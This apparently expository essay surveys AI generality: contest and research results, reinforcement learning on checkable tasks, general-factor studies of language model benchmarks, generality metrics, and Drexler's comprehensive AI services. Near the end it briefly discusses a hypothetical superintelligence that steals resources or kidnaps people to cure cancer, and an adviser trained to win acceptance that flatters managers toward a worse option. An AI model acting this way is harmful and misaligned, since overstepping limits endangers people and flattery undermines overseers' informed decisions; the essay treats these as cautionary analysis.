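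On these problems, AI systems have done what no mathematician had managed alone. That performance is superhuman, but it doesn't show that the models are better than the best mathematicians at every part of the work. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and nobody has given a group of mathematicians the same list for comparison.

Purpose-built systems can still help the strongest models. Liu and colleagues developed Pharos, which organises AI agents into something like a research group, with a shared record of the routes they have tried. Using GPT-6 Astra, Pharos found a new proof of a result in algebraic geometry in 20 hours, while Astra alone failed even with an expert's guidance. This is a single case selected by Pharos's developers, but it resembles the IOI results, where much of the gain also came from the system around the model. In both cases, people specialised how the model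 was used and could leave the model itself general.

### Training on checkable tasks

Contest problems suit reinforcement learning because a computer can often tell whether an attempt succeeded. In a common version of the method, the model attempts the same problem several times. Each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. In simplified form, the training signal for the attempt is

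$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for that problem. If four out of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a signal of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the successful attempts. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Useful problems are therefore ones that the model can solve only some of the time.

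Like AlphaZero's self-play, this method relies on a clear result that takes little computation to obtain. But a language model starts with extensive knowledge from human writing.

One interpretation of the contest results is that general training now produces superhuman skill. Fable 5 earned full marks without a special version, and the proof about unit distances drew on two distant fields. There is also some evidence that training in some subjects improves performance in others. After training a version of Nemotron 3 Ultra on science, mathematics and programming, NVIDIA applied reinforcement learning to subjects such as sociology and the humanities. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, scores rose significantly in all domains, including those this stage had not targeted.

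Alternatively, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can be interpreted as specialisation within a general model. Chess is evidence for this. It is as easy to check as programming, yet general-purpose models that excel at programming still play chess worse than human masters, presumably because their developers have put much less effort into it.

The way NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra also supports this interpretation. When the company trained one model on everything at once, each subject supplied only a small part of each batch of examples, which weakened the signal, as Goldfeder and colleagues describe. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist versions as "teachers". The general model then wrote answers in every subject, and the relevant teacher calculated how likely it would have been to write each word fragment. Training made the general model more likely to write what the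 teachers would have written.

| Test | General model before | Specialist teacher | General model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (LiveCodeBench) | 87.4 | 92.4 | 89.0 |
| Olympiad mathematics (IMOAnswerBench) | 84.5 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| Working at a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 |

In programming contests, the general model made up only 32 per cent of the gap between itself and its teacher:

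$$\frac{89.0 - 87.4}{92.4 - 87.4} = 0.32$$

The general model came much closer to its teacher in software repair and outperformed it on command-line tasks. NVIDIA suspects that training on office tasks helped with the command-line work. It attributes the remaining gap in self-contained reasoning to additional data used to train the teacher but not the general model, so the gap isn't good evidence that the subjects interfered with one another.

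Both interpretations seem partly right. General training gives a model language, knowledge and a wide range of methods, and reinforcement learning then builds exceptional skill on the tasks that developers choose. The interpretations differ over work that nobody can check easily, such as business strategy. If superhuman skill comes mostly from general training, it should spread to strategy as models improve. Otherwise, skill at strategy should lag well behind skill at programming. Contests can't settle this because their problems are designed to be checkable.

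The results show that developers no longer have to give up breadth to get exceptional contest performance. It is less clear whether they could get the same performance without breadth. NVIDIA built its specialized contest models from general-purpose ones, which saved most of the work of teaching them to read a problem and write code.

### Whether progress stops at human level

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's case for expecting AI to go beyond the best humans. They make three claims:

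1. AI is already superhuman at several tasks, including chess, Go and predicting protein structures.
2. AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman ability should appear in more and more tasks.
3. Nobody has given a principled reason why progress should stop when a system matches the most capable people.

Their examples of superhuman performance were all specialist systems, while their best general-purpose example, o1, was only approaching expert level. Their argument therefore depended on the assumption that general systems would eventually do what specialist systems had done. The 2026 contest and research results support that assumption for programming and mathematics.

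Shah and colleagues call their evidence for the third claim "somewhat anecdotal", because they mainly looked for a counterargument and found none. They add that AlphaZero and AlphaFold work very differently from people, so human limits need not apply to them. Running many copies of a human-level system at high speed could also produce results that people can't achieve. Ultra-CC is a modest example of this, because its individual attempts were far from superhuman.

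One possible reason for a ceiling is that language models learn by imitating human writing. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks removes this limit, because a test can confirm that a program is correct even if no person could have written it. For other tasks, somebody has to judge the answers. A model that drafts legal strategies can improve only as far as its judges can tell a better strategy from a worse one. This limit would be practical rather than fundamental, and Shah and colleagues hope to overcome it by having AI systems help people judge. That approach could fail in the way NVIDIA's IMO entry did on its two unsolved problems, where the AI judges overrated the proofs and adding more of them did not correct the error.

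## Whether a model's abilities rise together

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others. In 2023 and 2024, for example, a model that answered science questions better than its rivals probably also wrote better code. Several research groups have studied this pattern with the methods psychologists apply to human test scores. Most found a strong general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

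A model's scores on different abilities can move together for several reasons, and only some of these mean that a developer who improves one ability will tend to improve the rest. A strong general factor seems to count against separating generality from performance only when it arises for one of those reasons.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

Researchers start with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each test. They standardise each column by subtracting the test's average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. A standardised score of +1 means that a model is one standard deviation above average on that test, whether the test is easy or hard.

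They then calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. The correlation is +1 if every model has the same standardised score on both tests, 0 if a model's score on one doesn't help predict its score on the other, and −1 if the two scores are exact opposites.

Suppose there are only two tests, with standardised scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ and a positive correlation $r$. A researcher can describe each model by a sum and a difference instead of two separate scores:

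$$s = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad d = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The variance (the square of the standard deviation) is $1 + r$ for the sum and $1 - r$ for the difference. If $r$ is 0.8, these are 1.8 and 0.2, so the sum accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance of 2. We can then estimate both of a model's scores quite well from their sum.

The sum is the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model. With more tests, there are further components, each uncorrelated with those before it. The components' variances, called eigenvalues, add up to the number of tests. Researchers call the first component a general factor when it accounts for a large share of the variance and gives every test a positive weight.

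### Nineteen models and five tests

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 language models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 19 of them had scores on all five tests in his main analysis:

- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects
- GSM8K, arithmetic problems in words
- MATH, competition mathematics
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
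- GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions

| Component | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.50 | 90.0% |
| Second | 0.35 | 6.6% |
| Third | 0.10 | 1.9% |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.9% |
| Fifth | 0.03 | 0.6% |

The eigenvalues should add up to 5 and in fact add up to 5.03, a discrepancy too small to matter. They also give an effective number of dimensions, which would be 5 if all the components were equal and 1 if the first accounted for everything:

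$$\frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_5)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_5^2} = \frac{5.03^2}{4.50^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.03^2} \approx 1.2$$

The five tests therefore behave almost like a single test. The first component gives them nearly equal weights, between 0.44 and 0.46, so it is nearly an average of the standardised scores. Krakauer rescales this component so that the weakest of the 19 models, Llama 2 70B Chat, scores 0 and the strongest, o1-preview, scores 100. GPT-4 scores 58 on this scale.

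To test whether chance could produce such a result, he shuffled each column of the table 10,000 times, which removes any connection between the tests. The first eigenvalue was below 2.06 in 95 per cent of the shuffles, compared with 4.50 in the original table. The second eigenvalue, 0.35, was no larger than chance would produce.

In human test scores, the first component typically accounts for only 40 to 60 per cent of the variance. It would be a mistake to conclude that language models have a more unified intelligence than people, partly because the share depends on the number of tests. If there are $K$ tests and every pair has the same correlation $r$, the first component's share is

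$$\frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}$$

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 75 per cent of the variance in scores for two tests, 60 per cent for five and about 53 per cent for 20. The share falls as tests are added, even though the tests are equally closely related in all three cases.

The 19 models also differ from one another far more than adults do, ranging from fairly early chatbots to models that reason at length. Giving the same tests to children aged five to 18 would produce very high correlations too, because older children do better at nearly everything. Krakauer allows for this by fitting a straight line to the scores on each test over time, then analysing only how far each model is above or below the line. The first component's share falls from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations stay positive. General progress over time therefore explains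 some of the pattern but not most of it.

### The apparent fall since 2024

The title of Krakauer's paper refers to a decline in the general factor. He divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis without GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
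| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He suggests that models' abilities rose together while every company used the same method, larger networks and more data, and diverged when companies began to specialise. The last period includes the first models trained to reason at length, which are especially good at mathematics and science.

But the last figure, 64 per cent, comes from only four models. When the scores of seven models on four tests were shuffled to make them unrelated, one shuffle in 20 still produced a share at least that high, and chance has even more influence with only four models. So the figure is weak evidence that a general factor still existed after September 2024, and equally weak evidence that it had declined. A better comparison is between the two middle periods, each with seven models and all five tests. The share still falls, from 92 to 77 per cent, though seven models is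 also a small sample.

Correlations between test scores may also have fallen because the best models were close to full marks on several tests by late 2024. If four models score 94, 95, 96 and 96 per cent, the differences may depend on a few badly written questions, and there is no reason to expect the same differences on another test. Correlations then drop even if the underlying abilities are still improving together.

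Krakauer also looks for trade-offs hidden beneath the general factor. After he subtracts the first component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between the remainders are negative, and the average is −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain one ability partly at the expense of another. However, the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. Because the first component is almost an average, the five remainders for each model must add up to roughly zero, just as a pupil who is above their own average in one subject must be below it in another. If five quantities vary equally and always add up to zero, their average correlation is exactly

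$$-\frac{1}{5-1} = -0.25$$

So the average of −0.24 is no evidence of a trade-off. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and arithmetic with programming (0.53). Models of the same overall strength therefore seem to differ mainly in whether they are better at hard reasoning or at routine execution.

### Larger samples

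Other researchers have found a general factor in much larger samples. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) analysed scores from two public leaderboards, covering 1,232 and 88 models, and reported a factor that explained 85 per cent of the variance. In a 2024 study of 591 models on 12 tests, he and the psychologist Gilles Gignac found a general factor that explained about 66 per cent. They concluded that the scores measured achievement, meaning accumulated knowledge and skill, more than intelligence.

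*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. It found three factors instead of one, though it used only 29 models and 27 tasks.

These early results describe old models, but newer models show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used tests and found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance.

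| Study | Models | Tests | General factor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić, larger leaderboard | 1,232 | Not comparable | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, time trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |

The shares are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different tests, models and statistical methods. In every study, though, one dimension accounts for well over half of the differences between language models on standard tests.

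Scores on some tests correlate only weakly with scores on others. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, in which the model completes a pattern of shapes. Scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on 11 standard tests. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the general factor may be strong partly because the standard tests resemble one another. Most consist of text questions about academic subjects, programming or mathematics.

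### What size explains

Larger models, trained with more data and computing power, tend to do better at almost everything, so the general factor might measure little more than size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tested this idea on 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of task, such as working out dates, recognising sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them.

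The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters could predict, the correlation was still 0.48. Size explains some of the correlation, but among models of the same size, those that do better on one task also tend to do better on the others. These models may differ in the quality of their training data or in how long their developers trained them.

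Kearns nevertheless argues that the general factor is a stand-in for model size. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks share. When Kearns included size in the analysis, there were three substantial factors, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. But the second analysis also rescaled the scores to allow for lucky guesses and the ceiling at full marks. Rescaling the scores without including size gave shares of 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the general factor seems to have been split up by the rescaling rather than by the inclusion of size.

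All three factors still rise with model size, but they start to rise at different sizes. Simple counting and reading dates improve in fairly small models. Tasks that need common sense, such as recognising sarcasm, improve at larger sizes, and following a long series of swaps improves mostly in the largest models.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found more support for the general factor, using over 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. They analysed answers to individual questions on six tests and compared six possible structures. They preferred one in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the test. The general factor rose with model size very consistently across contributors. Most of the test-specific factors had little connection with size. The main exception was MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, where larger models had an advantage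 beyond the general factor.

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. If greater size improves nearly every ability, a general factor will follow size closely but can still be a real feature of the models. The large model counts are a little misleading, however, because many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few originals. The factor is also better at sorting models into broad groups than at identifying the best ones. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by it, about 90 per cent of the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the top 1 per cent stayed in the top 1 per cent.

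Hardy and colleagues also found a possible trade-off. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the factor specific to instruction-following but worse on the factor specific to reasoning about stories, such as murder mysteries. The estimate of the second effect varied a lot between samples of questions. If it is right, a common form of training can improve one ability and weaken another while the general factor remains strong.

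### Why correlated scores don't settle the matter

Language models might improve at programming and history together because companies with more money improve both, even if training a model on programming didn't make it better at history. Similarly, if richer schools had both better laboratories and better sports grounds, the two would be correlated, even though building a new laboratory doesn't improve a school's football pitch.

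Several common causes of this kind affect language models. Developers train them on overlapping collections of text from the internet, so a model trained on more or better text improves in many subjects at once. The networks have similar designs. Companies also know which tests their customers and rivals look at, and work to raise their models' scores on all of them.

A general factor is therefore good evidence that most abilities will improve when a company builds its next general-purpose model in the usual way. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a company trains a model on only one subject. Finding that out requires changing the training and measuring the effect, as NVIDIA did when it trained specialist versions of its model and compared them with the original.

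The choice of systems matters even more. Suppose a sample consists of five specialists, each of which scores 100 on a different test and 0 on the other four. Every pair of tests then has a correlation of −0.25, because a system that scores 100 on one scores 0 on the other. The sample therefore has no general factor. A sample that mixed these specialists with language models could produce a strong factor, a weak one or none, depending on the proportions.

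All the studies of general factors described above tested only language models, leaving out specialised systems such as AlphaFold and chess engines. A first component that explains 90 per cent of the variance shows that language models differ mainly in overall strength, but it can't show whether a superhuman specialist is possible.

### Measuring the generality of a single system

A general factor describes how the members of a group differ, as Yudkowsky pointed out about people, so it doesn't measure how general a particular model is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes two measures for a single system. Capability is how much the system can do, and generality is how evenly it covers tasks up to the limit of its ability.

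Both measures depend on how difficult each task is. Let $\psi(h)$ be the fraction of tasks of difficulty $h$ that the system solves. Capability is the area under this curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

Generality is $1/S$, where $S$ is the spread of the curve. The spread is small if the system solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and nearly nothing beyond it. It is large if the system fails some easy tasks and solves some hard ones. A formula with these properties is

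$$S^2 = 2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2$$

Three imaginary systems show how the two measures come apart.

| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks up to difficulty 2, none above | 2 | 0 | Unlimited |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty up to 4, none above | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| All tasks up to difficulty 4, none above | 4 | 0 | Unlimited |

The top row could be a reliable assistant that handles any simple request but nothing hard. The middle row could be a system that excels in half of all subjects and is useless in the rest. These two systems have the same capability, and an average score would not distinguish them. The bottom row is as general as the top one and more capable.

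The variation in a system's scores can be misleading for the same reason. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two agents that each average 62.5 per cent on six groups of questions. By the new measure, the second agent is more general because it answers the easy questions well in all subjects, whereas the first fails every question in one subject, including the easy ones. The first looks more general from the group scores because it gets some questions right in every group, while the second gets none right in two groups that contain only hard questions.

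Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measures to people, other animals and AI systems. They found that very specialised agents could be highly capable and that general ones could have little capability. On a test of completing letter series, for example, one person was more general but less capable than a computer program. Generality rarely levelled off in groups with high capability. In experiments like the letter-series test, however, "general" means covering all variants of one kind of puzzle, which is much narrower than covering both chemistry and law.

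They also offer a reason why generality might be an advantage. If all tasks are equally common and equally valuable, a system with limited resources does best by mastering the easy tasks in every field before attempting hard ones in any. This helps explain why animals and general-purpose assistants have broad abilities. The argument doesn't apply to a drug company, which gains far more from solving one very hard chemistry problem than from solving many easy problems in other fields.

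Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want developers to measure generality in this way and stop looking for a hidden quantity called intelligence. But their version of the formula calculates how far the tasks that a system solves are from their average difficulty, so the spread grows as the system masters harder tasks. The system in the bottom row of the table would count as less general than the one in the top row merely because it is more capable, which would again mix up the two properties.

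The results depend heavily on whether difficulty is measured by how hard people find a task or how hard language models find it. A model that solves olympiad problems but miscounts the objects in a photograph has a large spread by the human measure. The same model looks more general by the other measure, because counting the objects then ranks as a difficult problem.

### Profiles instead of a single factor

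*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks on 18 kinds of difficulty, including logical reasoning, understanding other people's minds and knowledge of particular fields. Each scale runs from 0, for a task that makes no such demand, to a top grade of 5 or above. A model's results then give it an ability level on each scale, without comparison with other models. A model at level 2 in one ability will probably fail a task that needs level 4, however strong its other abilities are.

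One study tested 15 language models from three families on 63 kinds of task. The models' knowledge depended mostly on their size. Their logical and quantitative reasoning improved when developers trained them to work through problems at length and, more surprisingly, so did their understanding of other minds. A developer can therefore raise some abilities much more than others by choosing whether to build a larger model or train it to reason at length. But this separates only broad groups of abilities, because training a model to reason at length improved several kinds of reasoning at once.

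### Uneven results within one model

The best models of late 2026 do very well on some tests and fairly poorly on others. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to a day. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had models control a simulated robot in ten tasks.

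| Test | Model | Result | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics calculations | GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | The correct final answer |
| Remote Labor Index | GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | Work at least as good as a human professional's |
| Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | The same |
| Simulated robot | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 of 100 | Completing the task |

These scores are on different scales. Scoring 98 per cent in physics and 21 per cent in freelance work doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra is almost five times better at physics, because each score also depends on how hard the tasks were. The robot score comes from a newer model, and it is hard to say whether 61 is good without a human result on the same tasks.

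The first two rows do support a comparison with people, since they concern the same model and both refer to professional work. GPT-6 Astra almost always completed a calculation that would take an expert hours, but its freelance work was worse than a professional's about four times out of five. The physics problems were well defined and each had one correct answer, whereas a freelance project may involve several kinds of file and a client who hasn't said everything they want.

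Differences can be just as large within a single task. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models from 2025 on a game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that are already empty. The models could see all their earlier moves. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when the game appeared only as a picture, and 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words that contained no new information. People did about as well with pictures as with words.

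People and models also made different mistakes. The human players mostly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, and scored almost perfectly once they could look at a record. The models had that record from the start and still lost track of what followed from it. On the full set of tests, only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to do worse in the same conditions as people. For the other eight, the difficulty of a condition for people was either unrelated or inversely related to its difficulty for the model. Newer models probably score higher, but the results show that a task can be easy for people and hard for a model that beats them elsewhere.

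### The case against ranking intelligence on a line

The philosopher Susan Schneider calls systems with such a mixture of strengths and weaknesses "savant systems". Her examples are chatbots, which have a much broader range of abilities than a chess program. They surpass people in some ways but fail at things that most adults find simple. She warns that AI could surpass people in important ways without ever becoming just like a person, so anyone who waits for that to happen first may be caught off guard.

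Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on this idea with their notion of "strange intelligence", a term they prefer to "savant", which many autistic people object to. Intelligence is strange to the extent that it differs from our own. An octopus's intelligence is stranger than a dog's, and an AI system's is stranger than either. An AI system has no evolutionary history, no body to feed and a very different internal structure, so they expect its pattern of abilities to differ from ours as well.

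They therefore object to ranking all minds on a single line, as Bostrom's graph does. A system's place on that line depends on how much each kind of task counts. The human standard is also unstable, because people once treated chess as a peak of intelligence but stopped when computers mastered it. Using human strengths to measure all minds is also arbitrary, since people can't detect electric fields in water or, with very rare exceptions, calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

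On this view, one absurd mistake shows that a model has a blind spot, not that it lacks ability in general. When an image classifier mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle, an error no person would make, critics often conclude that it understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions and nobody thinks them unintelligent for it. By the same reasoning, a brilliant result on one test is not evidence of broad competence, a point Bostrom and Yudkowsky also made about IQ scores.

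Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. The general-factor studies seem to contradict them, because abilities are strongly correlated across language models. In Krakauer's sample of 19 models, one number preserves 90 per cent of the variance on five tests, so a single scale works well for comparing those models on those tests.

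But correlated skills need not be equal skills. Suppose three successive models have these scores:

| | Physics | Freelance work |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 5 |
| Model B | 70 | 15 |
| Model C | 90 | 25 |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1, and a single component accounts for all of the variance. Yet model C is excellent at physics and poor at freelance work. The analysis can't show this gap because it first subtracts each test's average, which removes any difference in level between the two skills. Language models can therefore have a strong general factor and still be much better at some skills than others.

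For the same reason, a general factor can't show when AI will overtake people. If a human professional would score 60 in physics and 50 in freelance work, model B is already ahead in physics, but model C is still far behind in freelance work. If freelance scores keep rising by 10 points per model, the sixth model will be the first to pass the human level there, four generations after model B passed it in physics.

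Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that savant systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually everything, because machines built so differently from us will probably always have some weak spots. Those weak spots may change, however. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent about a year later. A system can also be very uneven and still be superhuman at everything. Its weakest skill might be slightly better than the best human's and its strongest a thousand times better. Such a system would be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense if it greatly exceeded people in nearly all the areas that matter.

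## Drexler's proposal: general capability from many specialised services

A collection of AI systems could be good at everything even if each system is good at only one thing. Eric Drexler developed this idea into the main alternative to Bostrom's account. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he calls such a collection "comprehensive AI services". If he is right, people could get superhuman help with any task without building a superintelligent agent, meaning a single system that plans and acts in the world to achieve its own goals.

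In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) sees a parallel between this proposal and Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology, where Drexler favoured manufacturing things with atomic precision over building tiny machines that copy themselves.

### How the services add up

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. It delivers a limited result, using limited resources, in a limited time. Translating a letter is a service, and so is checking a circuit design. The argument has five steps:

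1. AI research consists of many different tasks, such as inventing training methods, searching for better network designs, writing tests and designing chips. None of them requires a system that can do everything.
2. If AI will eventually be able to do any human task, it will be able to do these too, and developers can automate them one at a time.
3. The results speed up further research. AI technology as a whole then improves itself, although no single program rewrites itself.
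4. Building a new AI system is also a task, so there can be services that do it. When somebody needs something that no existing service can do, they build one that can.
5. The collection can therefore grow to cover any task, at a superhuman level, while each service in it remains limited.

Drexler accepts that the third step could lead to an intelligence explosion and denies only that a self-modifying agent has to drive it. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, explains most of the proposal clearly but seems to get this part wrong. He writes that automating every part of AI research would be nobody's first choice, whereas Drexler calls it a natural consequence of progress.

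The generality comes from the fourth step. For Drexler, general intelligence is the ability to develop new abilities, and the collection of services has it even if no single service does. Bostrom's seed AI similarly uses its skill at AI research to gain other skills, but it adds them to itself, while Drexler's development services put each new skill into a separate product. A translation program, for example, doesn't need to know how to build translation programs. The collection resembles Bostrom's collective superintelligence, except that its members need not be minds.

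### Finding the right service

A collection of thousands of services is useful only if each request reaches the right one. Drexler suggests describing both tasks and services as lists of numbers, or vectors, as neural networks already do with words and images. The system then compares the vector of a task, $\mathbf{t}$, with the vector of each service, $\mathbf{s}$. A common measure is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{s}}{|\mathbf{t}|\,|\mathbf{s}|}$$

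which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Suppose the three numbers stand for language, images and chemistry, and the task of translating a chemical patent has the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6). An ordinary translator at (1, 0, 0) scores 0.8, a program that predicts chemical reactions at (0, 0, 1) scores 0.6, and a face recogniser at (0, 1, 0) scores 0. The translator is the best available match, but not a very close one. If many such patents arrive, it may be worth building a chemical translator at (0.7, 0, 0.7), which would score 0.99. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers. Drexler notes that the retailer Alibaba already used this kind of matching to recommend products, with billions of items and customers.

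Drexler pictures the services as tiles on a floor. Narrow services are small tiles, and a service that can train others is a large tile underneath. The large tile covers tasks that the small ones miss, but it is slow and expensive the first time it handles a task. This explains how a simple request could be matched to a service, but not how a large project gets divided into requests, which several of Drexler's critics think is the hard part.

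### Learning and competence

Drexler thinks the usual definitions of superintelligence conflate the ability to learn with competence, or what a system can already do. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, and Bostrom's definition is similar. Both definitions concern competence. We call an expert intelligent for his competence, but we also call a child intelligent because she learns quickly. Competence can exist without learning, since an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve problems brilliantly.

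Drexler argues that the distinction between learning a task and performing it matters a great deal for AI, though it seldom matters for people because they usually do both with the same brain.

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Performing and learning | Happen together | Can be separate |
| Experience | One person's, in sequence | Pooled from many copies, in parallel |
| Learning from experience | Unavoidable | Optional |
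| Passing on knowledge | Teaching and study | Download |

A carmaker, for example, can collect driving records from its whole fleet, train a new version of its software centrally, test it and then send it to every car. The software doesn't have to learn while it's in the car. Similarly, a company could sell a superhuman system that doesn't change after testing.

Bostrom mentions both abilities, since his definition of general intelligence includes learning. Drexler usefully adds that a product may need only one of them. But Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, pointed out in a summary of Drexler's proposal that fixing a system's network does not stop it from acquiring information. The system could read a genetics textbook, store notes and use them in a plan. Developers who had tested it thoroughly might still not know what it could do after a week of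 reading.

Drexler also separates what a system knows from what it does. The best possible translation system might need deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all of them, but it would still only translate. The Levels of AGI table cannot show this combination of broad knowledge and a narrow task.

### Designing and testing a drug

A paper from MIRI describes a hypothetical superintelligent system given the task of curing cancer. Such a system might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments unless somebody has ruled those actions out. Drexler replies that medical research isn't one task, and he finds it hard to imagine developers training a single system to do all of it.

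Drexler lists the activities that medical research involves and, separately, describes how services could work together on an engineering design. A drug project that used services in this way might proceed as follows.

| Stage | What the services do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | One discusses the request in ordinary language; another turns it into a technical specification | What the drug should achieve and which side effects are tolerable |
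| Design | One proposes molecules, others predict how each would behave, and the best go back for improvement | Which of several candidates to pursue, given their costs, benefits and risks |
| Criticism | Rival services look for signs of toxicity and propose alternatives | Whether the project deserves more money |
| Laboratory work | Planning services choose experiments and analyse the results | Whether to allow tests on animals |
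| Clinical trials | Services draft the trial plan and watch for side effects | Regulators approve the trial, doctors supervise it and patients consent |
| Learning from the result | Development services retrain the toxicity predictor on the new data | Whether to adopt the new version |

Suppose the company wants a drug that patients can absorb through the skin, and no existing service can predict which molecules will pass through it. The development services would collect measurements, train a predictor, test it on molecules it had not seen and add it to the collection of services. The project would gain a new ability without any of the services that worked on it becoming more general.

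The right-hand column needn't slow the work much, because the law already requires many of these decisions and the others are part of finding out what the client wants. But people can choose well only if the services advise them honestly, and Drexler has a proposal for that too. Imagine that molecule A is worth 10 to the company and molecule B is worth 6. A is hard to explain, so the managers have a 50 per cent chance of accepting it, while a flattering presentation would give B a 90 per cent chance. If developers train the adviser to get the best expected result, it will promote B:

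$$0.9 \times 6 = 5.4 \quad\text{against}\quad 0.5 \times 10 = 5$$

Drexler would instead train the adviser on the value of each molecule *if the managers accept it*. Those values are 10 and 6 however the adviser presents the molecules, so it gains nothing by flattering the managers. He admits that advisers trained this way may lose out to competitors, because customers may prefer an adviser that tells them what they like to hear.

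### Work with few examples

In 2020 Ngo contrasted two ways of building capable AI, which he regards as ends of a spectrum. In the task-based approach, developers train a system separately for each task, much as engineers had to design a different device for each use of electricity. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns broad skills on some tasks and applies them to others with little or no further training. His example was the language model GPT-2, which learned to predict the next word in a large collection of text and then did well on other language tests.

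Ngo thinks the task-based approach could achieve a lot where data are plentiful, perhaps automating most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. But he doubts it could produce a good AI chief executive. A company's strategy depends on its industry, culture, rivals and government, and on how all of these will change over decades. There are too few chief executives to learn from, and running a company, unlike chess, is very hard to simulate. People can do the job because they bring skills they learned elsewhere, such as planning, language and an understanding of other people. Ngo expects AI to become capable of the job in the same way, well before anyone could train it directly.

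Alexander raises a similar problem with planning a country's defence against a nuclear attack. There are hardly any past cases to learn from, so a planner would need something like common sense. According to Alexander, Drexler accepts that some tasks may need a system that has a fairly complete model of the world, can reason across many fields and learns as it goes. Drexler still calls this a service, because it needn't be an agent.

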